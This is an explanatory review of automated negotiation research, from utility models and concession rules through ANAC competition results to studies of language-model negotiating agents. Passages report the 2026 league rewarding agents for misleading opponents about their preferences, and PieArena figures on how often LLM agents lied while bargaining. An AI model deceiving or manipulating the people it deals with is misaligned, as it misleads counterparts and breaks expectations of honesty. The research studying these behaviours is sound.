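# What automated negotiation researchers say AI negotiating agents can achieve

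## What is a negotiating agent, and how does it find a deal?

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that studies programs that bargain. A negotiating agent is a program that makes, accepts and rejects offers on behalf of a person or organisation. The other party may be another program or a human. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the study of independent programs that interact, have built such agents since the 1980s. Since 2010 they have held a yearly contest between agents, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). More recently they have tried LLM agents, which run on a large language model and bargain in ordinary language.

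In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues hope that agents will reach deals that serve both sides better and save the people they represent time, expense and stress. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from economics and predates negotiating agents. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues still use it in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). They had five language models haggle over prices, with the parties taking turns as in a bargaining model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982.

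### Issues, offers and utilities

A formal negotiation starts from a list of issues, such as price, delivery date and the penalty for breach, each with a range of possible values. An offer picks one value for every issue. To compare offers an agent needs a utility function, a rule giving each possible deal a number for how good it is for one party. In 1998 Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, used a simple form. The agent scores each issue between 0 and 1, multiplies the score by a weight for how much the issue matters, and adds up the results:

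U(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ), where the weights w sum to 1.

The sum assumes that the value of an early delivery date does not depend on the price, though in real bargains it often does. More accurate models drop that assumption, but Baarslag and colleagues point out that even scoring a single proposal can then become computationally intractable.

A party's reservation value is the utility it gets if talks end without a deal, and a rational agent turns down anything worth less. When price is the only issue, this value sets the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will take. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, any price in between suits both. Neither knows the other's limit, so at the outset neither knows whether any price would suit both.

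Most of the work described here uses the alternating offers protocol, in which parties take turns to accept, make a counteroffer or walk away, usually with a deadline. The agent designed by Faratin and colleagues works out its next counteroffer and accepts the other side's offer if that offer scores higher. It breaks off once its deadline has passed. Because it demands less as time runs down, it may accept an offer late in the talks that it rejected at the start.

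### What makes one deal better than another

Suppose two parties have two issues to settle, A and B. They can give each issue wholly to one side or split it in half, so nine deals are possible. Party 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and party 2 has the reverse weights. Neither gets anything if the talks fail, so both reservation values are zero.

| Issue A | Issue B | Utility, party 1 | Utility, party 2 | Product |
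|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | Party 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Party 1 | Split | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Party 1 | Party 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Split | Party 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Split | Split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Split | Party 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Party 2 | Party 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Party 2 | Split | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Party 2 | Party 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Splitting both issues evenly gives each party 0.5. If each instead takes the whole of the issue it cares about more, each gets 0.8. This trade is an integrative deal, meaning that it leaves both parties better off than splitting every issue. The extra 0.3 apiece comes entirely from the difference in weights. If both parties had put 0.8 on A, their utilities would add up to 1 in every row, and no trade could benefit both.

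A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other. Five of the nine deals are on it, and the even split is not. Being on the frontier is only a weak reason to choose a deal, since the deal that gives party 1 everything is there too. The Nash bargaining solution, from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, is the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their reservation values. Here that is the trade, with a product of 0.64.

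This answer depends a lot on reservation values. If party 1 has an outside option worth 0.75, the trade yields a product of only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The deal in which party 1 takes all of A and half of B yields 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 and becomes the Nash bargaining solution. A party with a strong outside option gets a larger share, whether or not that is fair.

A computer could calculate the best deal if both parties published their utility functions. Rivals seldom do, because a party that admits it cares little about an issue has a weaker claim to something in return for conceding it. Faratin and colleagues wrote of their own agents that "it is not possible to optimize an unknown function". An agent therefore has to search for a deal by making offers and watching the replies. It may use the replies to build an opponent model, an estimate of what the other party wants or will do.

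### Conceding by the clock

The search needs a concession strategy, a rule for how much less an agent asks for as talks go on. Faratin and colleagues designed theirs for software inside a company. Their test case was British Telecom's process for quoting a customer the price of a network. Up to six kinds of agent took part, handling sales, customer service, design, legal advice, surveying and vetting customers. They had to agree on who would do what and by when, and in some cases at what price.

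Their simplest rule depends only on time:

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × (t / t_max)^(1/β)

Here t is the time elapsed, t_max is the deadline, κ is the fraction of its range that the agent gives away in its first offer, and α(t) is the fraction it has given away by time t. A buyer whose acceptable prices run from min to max offers min + α(t) × (max − min), while a seller asks for min + (1 − α(t)) × (max − min). At the deadline α equals 1 and the agent offers its limit. How early it concedes before then depends on β. Faratin and colleagues call agents that concede late (β below 1) "Boulware" and those that concede early (β above 1) "Conceder".

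For a buyer with a range from 100 to 200 and κ = 0, β = 0.1 gives α = 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, at half time, so the late conceder offers 100.10. With β = 10, α is about 0.93 and the early conceder offers 193. After nine-tenths of the time, the two offers are about 135 and 199. Conceding late therefore helps the buyer if the other side is still negotiating near the end. It can also lose a deal that would have suited both sides. When two late conceders have different deadlines, the one with less time reaches its limit and leaves while the other has barely changed its offer.

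The 1998 model also has rules that respond to scarce resources and rules that imitate the other side's concessions, as in tit for tat. An agent can combine the rules, for instance by giving time-based rules three times the weight of imitation, and can change the weights as the deadline approaches.

None of this finds the trade in the two-issue example. If both agents apply the same time-based rule to A and B, each concedes on the two issues in equal proportion, and they end up splitting both issues in half, which is worth 0.5 to each. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes a remedy that the same group added later. The agent looks for an offer that is closer to the other party's last offer but worth just as much to itself. Party 1, holding out for 0.8, can ask for all of A and none of B, which party 2 would like best among the offers worth 0.8 to party 1.

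### Changing what the parties want

The methods described so far change the offers but keep the utility functions fixed. Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER, from the mid-1980s, could try to change both. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, count Sycara and Nicholas Jennings among the scholars who laid the foundations of multi-agent systems. Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, another pioneer, worked with Sycara on the logic of argument between agents and built agents that bargain with people in simulated international crises.

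Most distributed AI of the 1980s dealt with programs that shared their main goals. In *Argumentation*, Sycara (1989) wanted to handle cases where a program could not assume the parties would cooperate and had to get them to do so. In *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation*, Sycara (1988) also noted that the goals in a labour dispute are vague and that nobody knows the parties' utilities precisely. Her program was a mediator and represented neither side. *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (Sycara 1991) explains that it negotiated separately with the company and the union.

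*Patching up Old Plans* (Sycara, 1988) follows one dispute through the PERSUADER program. The union at Thompson Inc., a maker of airplane frames, wants 15% more in wages and 7% more in pensions, no subcontracting, and strict seniority in promotions and layoffs. The company wants no increases, unlimited subcontracting, and no seniority rule.

1. It searches its memory for similar contracts. It finds none from a competitor, so it takes the contract of a car-chassis maker in Oregon (10% on wages, 4% on pensions, subcontracting for limited periods) and borrows a seniority clause from a maker of steel cases.
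2. It adjusts the figures for differences in industry and region, which gives 12% and 5%.
3. It checks whether the company can pay. The company cannot, but a truck-frame maker in the same position had passed the cost on to customers. Buyers of airplane frames are not sensitive to price, so the figures stand. The program then finds that Thompson has had recent losses of 3%. With no past case to go by, it falls back on a rule of thumb and takes half that figure off each increase, leaving 10.5% and 3.5%.
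4. It looks for past failures of similar terms. An earlier union had complained that its employer used subcontractors instead of recalling laid-off workers, so the program adds a condition that no union member may lose work.
5. It puts the proposal to both sides. Thompson objects that many of its key employees are junior and would be the first to go. PERSUADER retrieves an earlier impasse over the same point and exempts key employees from the seniority rule.

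When a party rejects a proposal, the program first tries to persuade that party with arguments, because changing the terms may upset the side that had already agreed. If the arguments fail, it looks for an amendment that should raise the objecting party's satisfaction by more than it lowers the other side's. It stops after a set number of proposals, as real talks do when a strike deadline arrives.

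Sycara's earlier paper, *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (1985, published under the name Sycara-Cyranski), explains how the program picks an argument. The program has a tree of each party's goals. A company's tree has profit at the top, lower production costs and higher sales beneath it, and wages further down. The program looks for a link between the disputed issue and something the party values more. If a union rejects a wage offer, the program can argue that higher pay would make the firm uncompetitive and lead to layoffs. A union that cares more about jobs than wages should then give way. Sycara ranked six kinds of argument from weakest to strongest: moral principle, special circumstances such as hazardous work, prevailing practice in the industry, the party's own past contracts, self-interest, and threats. She based the ranking on her reading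 of many arguments from labour mediation, not on an experiment. *Dispute Mediation* (Sycara, 1990) describes the program as a mediator in hypothetical negotiations, so PERSUADER demonstrated a mechanism, but how well it works with real unions remains an open question.

An argument that changes a party's weights also makes it harder to judge whether a deal is good, because a settlement may be on the Pareto frontier by the new weights but not by the old ones. The new weights are presumably the better guide if the argument gave the party true information, but not if it was a bluff.

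### Three approaches and their prospects

In 2001, Jennings and colleagues treated every negotiation as a search through the space of possible agreements, and sorted the field's existing methods into three ways of conducting that search.

Game theorists study what a rational agent should do when the other side is rational too, and design protocols with provable properties. In one protocol, both parties make an offer in every round, and each must either concede or repeat its last offer. Under a strategy named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen, the party with more to lose from a breakdown concedes just enough that the other party then has more to lose. Two agents that follow this strategy are certain to reach a Pareto-optimal deal. But each has an incentive to deviate at the last step, and the number of calculations grows exponentially. Jennings and colleagues also objected more broadly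 that the theory assumes people can state their preferences consistently and that computation takes no time or resources.

The heuristic approach, which includes the time-based rule, gives up the guarantees. Its agents examine only part of the space and settle for deals that are good but often not the best available. Researchers can't predict from theory alone how these agents will perform against one another, so they have to test them extensively. ANAC later gave researchers a common place to do this.

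Argumentation-based agents, such as PERSUADER, exchange reasons along with offers. A reason can save a lot of searching, since "the delivery date is too late" rules out many deals at once, while a bare refusal rules out only one. Threats and promises can make new deals acceptable, and a party can introduce a new issue. But building and weighing arguments takes considerable effort, and the other side may be lying. Jennings and colleagues, writing two decades before LLM agents made it easy to argue in plain language, expected such agents to remain a small but important class.

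They did not expect any one approach to prove best, and saw three pieces of work ahead: a guide to which technique suits which problem, a way for users to instruct their agents, and agent behaviour predictable enough that people would be willing to delegate. Sixteen years later, Baarslag and colleagues found that the guide was partly done. Fully autonomous negotiators were still rare outside the laboratory. Preference elicitation, which means finding out from the represented party what it values and how much, remained largely unaddressed.

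That gap affects every utility in the table above. People find it hard to put weights on what they want, and they tire of being asked. Their preference between two deals can reverse when the same outcome looks like a loss instead of a gain, and they care whether the other side listened and whether they lost face. Suppose party 1 actually values A and B equally, but its agent uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The trade then gives party 1 a utility of 0.5, the same as it would get from splitting everything evenly, while party 2 still gets 0.8.

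## What have the yearly agent competitions shown?

ANAC is a tournament in which research teams submit their agents as code and the organisers pair the agents over a set of negotiation scenarios. Each agent knows its own utility function but not its opponent's. In most editions, the agent with the highest average utility across its sessions wins, and an agent gets only its reservation value from a session without a deal. The organisers publish the code afterwards, so later entrants can build on it.

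*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition had 7 participants in 2010 and more than 850 in total over the 16 editions to 2025. In 2025, 142 researchers in 42 teams competed for €2,500 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. In 2026, 78 agents qualified for the official tournaments (ANAC, 2026).

The organisers change the main league's task every year or two. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) describes the changes up to 2022, and the table adds the two latest editions.

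| Edition | Task in the main league |
|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Two agents with additive utility functions and no memory of earlier sessions |
| 2013 | Agents may store information between sessions, but opponents are anonymous |
| 2014 | Non-linear utility functions and about 10³⁰ possible deals |
| 2015–2018 | Three agents negotiate one deal; in 2017 and 2018 they meet repeatedly |
| 2019–2020 | Two agents, each with only partial knowledge of its own side's preferences |
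| 2021–2022 | Two agents that may learn from earlier meetings with a named opponent |
| 2025 | One agent makes a series of deals with different opponents |
| 2026 | Agents score extra points for misleading each other |

Since 2017 ANAC has also run specialised leagues, including ones for supply chains, bargaining with people and the board game Diplomacy. The 2021 task, for which the organisers wanted agents that learn, did not work well. The rules for storing data were so complicated that only eight teams entered, and only two of their agents learned anything between sessions.

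### How close the deals come to the Pareto frontier

The simplified 2022 edition drew 19 valid entries. The organisers generated a new scenario for every session, with 4 to 10 issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals. The agents had 60 seconds to agree, and both got zero if they failed. Renting later ran a longer version of the tournament, with 427,500 sessions, and measured how far the outcomes lay from the Pareto frontier, as a straight-line distance on a plot of the parties' utilities.

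| Agent | Own utility | Opponents' utility | Sessions with a deal | Distance to Pareto frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 | 0.696 | 89.1% | 0.113 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.721 | 0.740 | 94.5% | 0.069 |
| Agent007 | 0.660 | 0.851 | 99.0% | 0.036 |
| MiCROAgent | 0.640 | 0.515 | 70.9% | 0.291 |
| AgentFish | 0.590 | 0.911 | 99.7% | 0.033 |
| SmartAgent | 0.551 | 0.362 | 57.4% | 0.418 |

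The last two columns move together almost exactly. SmartAgent failed to agree in 43% of its sessions, and its average distance from the frontier was 0.42. ChargingBoul failed in 11%, and its distance was 0.11. A failed session leaves both agents with zero, which, as Renting points out, is worse for them than any deal would have been. In most of these scenarios, zero is probably about 1 away from the frontier, so the failures alone would account for nearly all of the distance. When these agents did agree, their deals seem to have been close to efficient.

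Reaching deals close to the frontier was not enough to win the tournament, though. AgentFish nearly always got a deal, but it scored 0.590 on average while its opponents scored 0.911. ChargingBoul came first in the rerun by holding out for more, although one in nine of its sessions ended without a deal. The top agents held out for good terms but conceded enough to avoid most breakdowns.

Memory helped some agents find that balance. DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner on both individual utility and the sum of the two parties' utilities, accepts a wider range of deals from an opponent if past sessions with that opponent went badly. When Renting erased the agents' memories after every session, DreamTeam109Agent fell from 3rd place to 17th. The top four agents in the rerun all learned from one session to the next. SmartAgent also learned between sessions, but this made its results worse.

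The exact rankings deserve some caution because winning depended partly on which other agents had entered. Renting worked out which agent would have won each of the 524,268 smaller tournaments that could be made from the same 19 agents, and every agent won at least some of them.

### MiCRO, a rule with no opponent model

One of the 19 agents had no learning mechanism and made no attempt to estimate what its opponent wanted. Its author was Dave de Jonge, of the research institute IIIA-CSIC in Barcelona. De Jonge (2022), in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, describes the strategy, whose name stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". It works as follows:

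1. Before the talks, the agent lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself.
2. On its turn, it checks whether the opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. If so, it proposes the next deal on its list.
3. If not, it repeats one of its own earlier offers, picked at random.
4. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

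A later version of the rule also keeps the agent from proposing or accepting any deal below its reservation value. The agent needs only a ranking of the deals, not exact utilities.

Two MiCRO agents could negotiate the earlier two-issue example, with party 1 making the first offer. Party 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on issue A, and party 2 puts 0.8 on issue B.

| Offer | Made by | Issue A goes to | Issue B goes to | Utility, party 1 | Utility, party 2 |
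|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party 1 | Party 1 | Party 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Party 2 | Party 2 | Party 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Party 1 | Party 1 | Split | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Party 2 | Split | Party 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Party 1 | Party 1 | Party 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Party 2 accepts the fifth offer because its own next proposal would have been worth 0.8 to it. The time-based agents of 1998 would have got only 0.5 each. MiCRO ranks whole deals, so each party first gives up what it values least, which here is what the other party wants most.

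The trade is also the Nash bargaining solution here, but MiCRO doesn't guarantee this because it counts offers without considering how much each one is worth. If party 1 had the outside option of 0.75 from the earlier example, two MiCRO agents would still agree on the trade, but it would no longer be the Nash bargaining solution.

De Jonge reports that MiCRO outperformed the top agents of ANAC 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019, many of which had elaborate opponent models. He concludes that the traditional ANAC domains may be too simple to show what a sophisticated strategy can do. He also acknowledges that MiCRO, though hard to exploit, can't exploit weaker opponents, so in a mixed field other agents collect points that it misses. His proof that the strategy is optimal holds only in certain types of domain and under assumptions about the opponent.

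In the 2022 competition, MiCRO officially finished 9th of 19, and in Renting's rerun it failed to reach a deal in 29% of its sessions. MiCRO stops making new offers when its opponent does, and the two can then repeat old offers until the deadline. It also made an average of 4,620 offers per session, which is manageable for a program but far too many for bargaining with a person.

MiCRO looks stronger on a different test, in which Renting imagined that each user picks one of the 19 agents as a representative, knowing how every pair performs. If everyone else picks MiCRO, nobody gains by picking another agent, so choosing MiCRO is an equilibrium. This test assumes perfectly rational users, while tournament averages assume every opponent is equally likely, and Renting considers both assumptions unrealistic. De Jonge co-authored that analysis, so it isn't an outside check on his agent. MiCRO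 entered again in 2023 and came second of 15.

Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, extended the rule to three parties. Their agent makes a new offer only if each of the others has made at least as many as it has. In that form the rule could deadlock, because an agent that accepts an offer makes no new one of its own, and the others then wait for it. They therefore count accepting an offer as a concession too. They ran the agent in ten scenarios from 2015 against the winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018:

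| Agent | Mean utility | Sessions with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017) | 0.796 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015) | 0.758 | 99.0% |

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues acknowledge that the lead over second place is small enough to be chance. They also found two equilibria: three users who all pick MiCRO have no reason to switch, and neither do three who all pick PonPoko, but the MiCRO users average 0.837 each and the PonPoko users only 0.746. The researchers take the results as a case for harder benchmarks. The results also make a good ANAC score in the classic domains fairly weak evidence that an agent understands its opponent, since an agent can get one without that understanding.

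### Several deals at once

The 2025 edition added a difficulty that MiCRO's simple list doesn't address. A "center" agent negotiated with several "edge" agents one after another, and its utility depended on the combination of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter bargains with a series of employers over salary and office days, and only the best deal counts. In another, a buyer wants, for example, ten units of a product and loses utility for every unit above or below that, so the value of a deal with the first seller depends on what later sellers will agree to.

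The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sellers. If each of five sellers has 20 possible deals, or no deal, there are 21⁵, or about 4 million, combinations. Aydoğan and colleagues call this "memory explosion" the biggest challenge of the league. Of the 17 teams that entered, 12 reached the final, and two tied for first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL built a tree of possible future deals, estimated how likely each was, and stopped searching at a fixed depth. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to decide how fast to concede.

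Two of the top three agents, SAC Agent and the third-place finisher, bargained as though each deal were the last. The organisers say that this shortcut limits performance, and in principle it must. But the extra computation needed to look ahead seems to have roughly offset the gain from better deals, at least with the methods the teams had in 2025.

Simple methods also did well in the supply chain league, where each agent runs a factory in a simulated market and is scored on its profit. The agent negotiates with suppliers and customers at the same time and pays penalties if it can't meet its obligations. In one track the goods perish at the end of each day, and in the other the factories can store them at a cost. For the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb about the business rather than complex models of their opponents. AS0, which won the track with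 storage, sets a minimum price from its expected manufacturing and storage costs, so that every contract should make money.

Progress in this league may be slowing. From 2020 on, every finalist could beat the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the 2024 winner of the perishable-goods track still scored highest, at 1.0915 against 1.0896 for the best newcomer. The final 2026 leaderboards in ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026) are mixed. In the perishable-goods track, two of the 2025 winners still ranked third and fifth of about 20, while in the other track AS0 had dropped to tenth of 22.

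Profit in a crowded market is a different measure from the quality of a deal between two parties. An agent can do well in this league by controlling costs, even if it misses trades that a better negotiator would have found. The league's results are therefore better evidence of how well agents run a factory than of how well they negotiate integrative deals.

### Extra points for deception

In 2026 the main league returned to negotiations between two agents over a single deal, and rewarded agents for misleading each other. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) illustrates this with two people dividing a fruit basket. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas. Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are honest, they might agree that Anna gets the cherries, Bart gets the bananas, and they split the apples equally. But if Anna knows what Bart likes, she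 can pretend that bananas are her favourite too, then "give up" the bananas in return for all the cherries and apples. Bart would think he had won a concession.

An agent's score has two parts. The first is its advantage: its utility from the deal minus its reservation value, divided by the most it could have gained. The second is its share of one extra point, which depends on how well each agent has guessed the other's preferences. At the end, each agent's estimate of the other's utility function gets an accuracy τ between 0 and 1. To calculate it, the organisers compare the order in which the estimate ranks the possible deals with the true order, using a standard measure called the Kendall rank correlation d:

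τ(A) = ½ (1 + d)

score of A = advantage of A + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

A perfect estimate has τ = 1, a random one about 0.5, and a fully reversed one 0. Agent A gains by estimating B's preferences accurately and by making its own hard to estimate. An agent without an opponent model gets none of the extra point. MiCRO would do badly on both counts, because it has no such model and proposes deals in the exact order of its own preferences.

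In the two-issue example, if both parties are honest and read each other perfectly, they make the trade, split the extra point, and score 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 each. If party 1 falsely convinces party 2 that B matters most to party 1, party 2's estimate has an accuracy of 0.75, so party 1 gets 0.57 of the extra point and party 2 gets 0.43. If party 1 also uses the false impression to win all of A and half of B, the scores are about 1.47 and 0.83. Party 1 gains 0.17 compared with the honest outcome, but the joint total falls from 2.6 to 2.3.

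The outcome is worse if both agents succeed in deceiving each other. Each then believes that the other wants the same issue it does, so neither sees a trade and an even split looks fair. They score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 each. A trade adds 1 point in total as long as at least one agent has a usable estimate of what the other wants. Deception can only shift that point from one agent to the other, and the false signals can prevent a trade that would have helped both.

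The rules reward accurate opponent models as well as misleading behaviour, and an agent that recognises a bluff is better able to find the trade. Aydoğan and colleagues say that the organisers wanted to study countermeasures along with deception. The end-of-season leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) doesn't show which incentive had the stronger effect in practice, because it doesn't separate points for good deals from points for deception. It covers 25,600 negotiations and has ChangAgent first with 5,154 points and AgentNexus_2.0 second with 5,092. The organisers announced the official winners on 20 August 2026.

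### Agents against people, and alongside them

ANAC ran a league for agents that negotiate with people as early as 2017, and revived the idea with a pilot at IJCAI 2025 in Montreal. People at the conference negotiated with agents in three scenarios: a trade negotiation, dividing survival tools on an island, and dividing groceries. The two sides took turns making offers and had five minutes or 100 offers to reach a deal. Aydoğan and colleagues report 1,456 negotiations.

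According to ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025), the 27 participants reached deals with the agents in 49% of the trade negotiations, 47% of the island ones and 40% of the grocery ones. The scoring rules make it hard to judge the agents by these low rates. Only the three best results counted for anyone who played a scenario more than four times, so a participant could demand a lot, walk away if the agent refused, and try again without losing points. The two winners played 177 and 203 times and finished with scores above 95 out of 100.

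The players were also not typical. The winners were Hossein Savari, who had led the team behind SAC Agent, and Shota Takayama, who had built one of that year's winning supply chain agents. The pilot is decent evidence that experts with unlimited retries can find an agent's weak spots, but much weaker evidence about ordinary people who get one chance.

The 2026 human-agent league changed several of these conditions. Its agents send text along with their offers, and entrants could build one by editing a language model's prompts. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) set out an optional first round against language models that imitate people with different personalities, followed by rounds against human negotiators recruited online. The organisers still let people practise by counting only their best sessions, which kept some of the incentive to gamble. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026)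 records separate awards for the agent's own advantage and for how its human counterparts rated it. The second award matters because an agent can win good terms in a way that makes people unwilling to deal with it again.

ANAC (2026) plans a Hybrid Intelligence league in Kyoto in 2027, in which an agent and a person will negotiate as a team against a third party. This is closer to how a cautious organisation would probably use such an agent. The team will be scored on its joint result, so the third party's gains will count only as far as they help to get a deal.

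## Do language-model agents find deals that serve both sides, and where do they fail?

Most ANAC agents exchange only offers, but an LLM agent can also ask the other side what it wants. It can explain why a late delivery would be a problem, or propose a term that wasn't already under negotiation. People who can't program can build one by instructing it in plain English.

Talk also creates problems. A remark such as "these usually go for about 80" may or may not be an offer, and researchers can't score a negotiation until they know. Bergemann and colleagues solved this by having their agents make binding offers with a separate command and use messages only for talk. Claims that the other side can't check, such as having a rival bid, are harder to deal with. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge how often 13 other models lied, and checked their judgments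 against those of human annotators. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Grok 4. For o4-mini-high it was 6% in negotiations over several issues and 47% when price was the only issue, probably because agents haggling over a price have little to argue with except costs and outside quotes. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the gains.

### Warm agents and ruthless ones

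The largest test of LLM agents so far is a competition led by MIT researchers. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios. In the sale of a chair, only the price mattered. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, which left room for integrative deals. The 2025 paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the journal version, gives a total of more than 180,000.

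The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents reached agreement more often in every type of scenario. When there were several issues, they also earned more for themselves and created more joint value, because fewer of their negotiations broke down. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and their effect on joint value was no longer significant. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they closed but created somewhat less joint value.

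A prompt called "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan, other agents walked away so often that it struggled to earn much. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as it could, and it did well at both. The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote down its aims, how important each issue was and when it would walk away before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for its own.

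Breakdowns lowered agents' scores in the 2022 ANAC tournament too, so a friendly manner plausibly helps if it keeps the other side talking. The evidence that warmth itself causes the better results is weaker, because participants wrote their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may have written better prompts in other ways. The rankings also compare GPT-4o-mini agents only with each other, so even the best could have missed many good trades.

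### Against business school students

Zhu and colleagues compared agents with people, using cases from MBA negotiation courses at an elite American business school. In one case, an employer and a candidate settle several terms of a job offer. The researchers measured the two parties' combined gain over their reservation values, as a share of the largest combined gain possible. Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated the case, and each model negotiated it with a copy of itself. The researchers also gave the models a planning aid that tracked what the other side seemed to want and set goals and tactics for each round.

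| Negotiators | Share of possible joint gain | With planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| MBA students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the aid, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, while the bottom three models in the table did significantly worse. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. The weaker models apparently could find better trades but often failed to keep track of the information they needed.

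These figures overstate how well language models in general negotiate, because the researchers started with 326 models and dropped those that couldn't complete this same case or couldn't walk away when no deal made sense. Two copies of the same model may also agree more easily than two different models would.

The trained MBA students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. In 68 sessions over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains. The second exercise was another job offer with several issues. The students had just been coached in trading one issue for another, and GPT-5 had the planning aid. Over 40 sessions, the students took 53.8% of the gains, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

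### Reaching a deal and reaching a good one

LLM agents now reach agreement most of the time, so the deal rate no longer says much about how well they negotiate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test called TERMS-Bench to look past it. They had 13 LLM agents each play 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated opponent. The opponent has a hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining stance, all of which the researchers know. When a deal is possible, they score the agent as follows:

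share of gains captured = deal rate × average share of gains per deal

The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals but differed in how much of the gains they captured. An agent that closed 98% of possible deals would score 0.29 if it took 30% of the gains in each, and 0.59 if it took 60%. The models also differed in how well they estimated the opponent's hidden traits and used the hints in its messages.

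When a buyer and seller negotiate only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested whether agents could increase the joint gain. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. The agents see pictures of the product and negotiate a price along with terms such as delivery time, returns or the length of a lease. The price cancels out when the two sides' utilities are added, so only the other terms affect the joint gain. If next-day delivery is worth $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $10, including it adds $20 to the joint gain at any price.

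Few deals came close to the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain without the other losing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5% of it in 21.2% of its deals, and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided, and only 8.5% of its deals were both efficient and reasonably even, compared with 8.1% of GPT-5.4's. No model exceeded 8.9% on that measure. On average, the agents captured between 57% and 67% of the possible joint gain, depending on the model.

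The frontier rate is a harsh measure, since one badly chosen term can take a deal off the frontier. The average joint gain is more informative, and losing a third or more of the possible gain is a serious shortfall. Some of that loss may come from misreading pictures rather than bad bargaining. One model's scores fell when it could not use the images. AgenticPay has no human baseline, so the students' 87% in the job case doesn't show that people would do better here.

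### Knowing what the other side wants without using it

Agents might miss trades because they don't know what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this explanation in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) by giving agents that information. The researchers used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, both open-weight models from 2025. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and trade-in value. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations under each condition and read the agents' written reasoning as well as their offers.

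Informed agents identified the other side's priorities correctly and early, but often didn't profit from them. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's utility rose and the seller's fell. The researchers traced this to individual turns by measuring two things:

1. How far did the new offer move towards what the agent believed the other side wanted?
2. How far did it move towards the agent's own top priorities?

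In a good trade, a party concedes something and gets something it values more in return, as when party 1 in the two-issue example gives up B to get A. These agents often conceded without asking for enough in return. The final terms depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what the parties valued.

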